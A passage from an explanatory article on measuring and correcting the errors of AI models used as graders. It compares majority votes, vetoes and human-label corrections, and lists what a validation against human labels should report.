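|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 points |
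| Majority of 14, original data | 14.8 points |
| Majority of 14, after repairing unreadable replies | 4.8 points |
| Veto by any 4 of 14, after the same repairs | 2.8 points |
| Correction using human labels | 1.2 points |

At first, the program couldn't match 9.7% of replies to a label, and most of the majority vote's improvement came from repairing these. A developer should check for unmatched replies before paying for more graders.

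The veto's error was small because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out in the total. It caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, which made up about 7.5% of all feedback, and rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. Only about a third of the items it rejected were invalid, so it would be a poor guide for a rewriter. The researchers also needed human labels to choose the threshold of four votes.

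The correction in the last row estimates each grader's error rates from five systems with human labels and applies them to a sixth. It did best, but it assumes those rates are the same for every system, which was false in Fiedler's tests. Most developers would probably do better to spend the money for a 14-model panel on human labels for the systems they want to compare.

### What a validation should report

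Validation means testing a grader against human labels. The most useful result to publish is a table for each system that counts how often each human label was paired with each grader label. Readers can use the table to calculate any agreement score and to see which labels the grader confuses and in which direction, neither of which is possible from a single kappa value.

A validation should report results for each label because a grader can be good at finding one fault and poor at finding another. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted faults in the work of AI research agents and checked whether graders scored the original higher than the damaged copy. Among faults in tool use, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 90.9% of those in the category "structure" but only 37.0% of those in "groundedness". Its overall figure of 50.8% doesn't show this difference. The 90.9% seems to come from only 11 cases, so a validation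 should also give the number of examples for each label.

Measuring the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each system shows whether its errors are uneven. Fiedler recommends reporting these with confidence intervals, along with the difference in J between systems. Even if the interval for that difference includes zero, that is not enough to justify using the same correction for both systems. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the intervals included zero and the two systems were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one grader and 5.7 with the other.

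Like balanced accuracy, J hides the balance between misses and false alarms, so a validation should list the two separately.

A few details of the procedure belong in the report too:

- whether the published rates are raw or corrected, and by which method
- how many human labels there were, and whether people chose those answers at random
- which sources of uncertainty the confidence intervals cover
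- how many of the grader's replies the program couldn't read, and what it did with them

For the television task, Lewis and colleagues' 700 human-labelled answers already provide much of the material. Running the six-label prompt on them would take 700 grader calls and a rule for matching the two lists of labels. The results would show whether the grader is lenient about partial answers and whether its false alarms differ greatly between systems. But 100 answers per system would be too few to detect a difference as small as 3% versus 4.7%.
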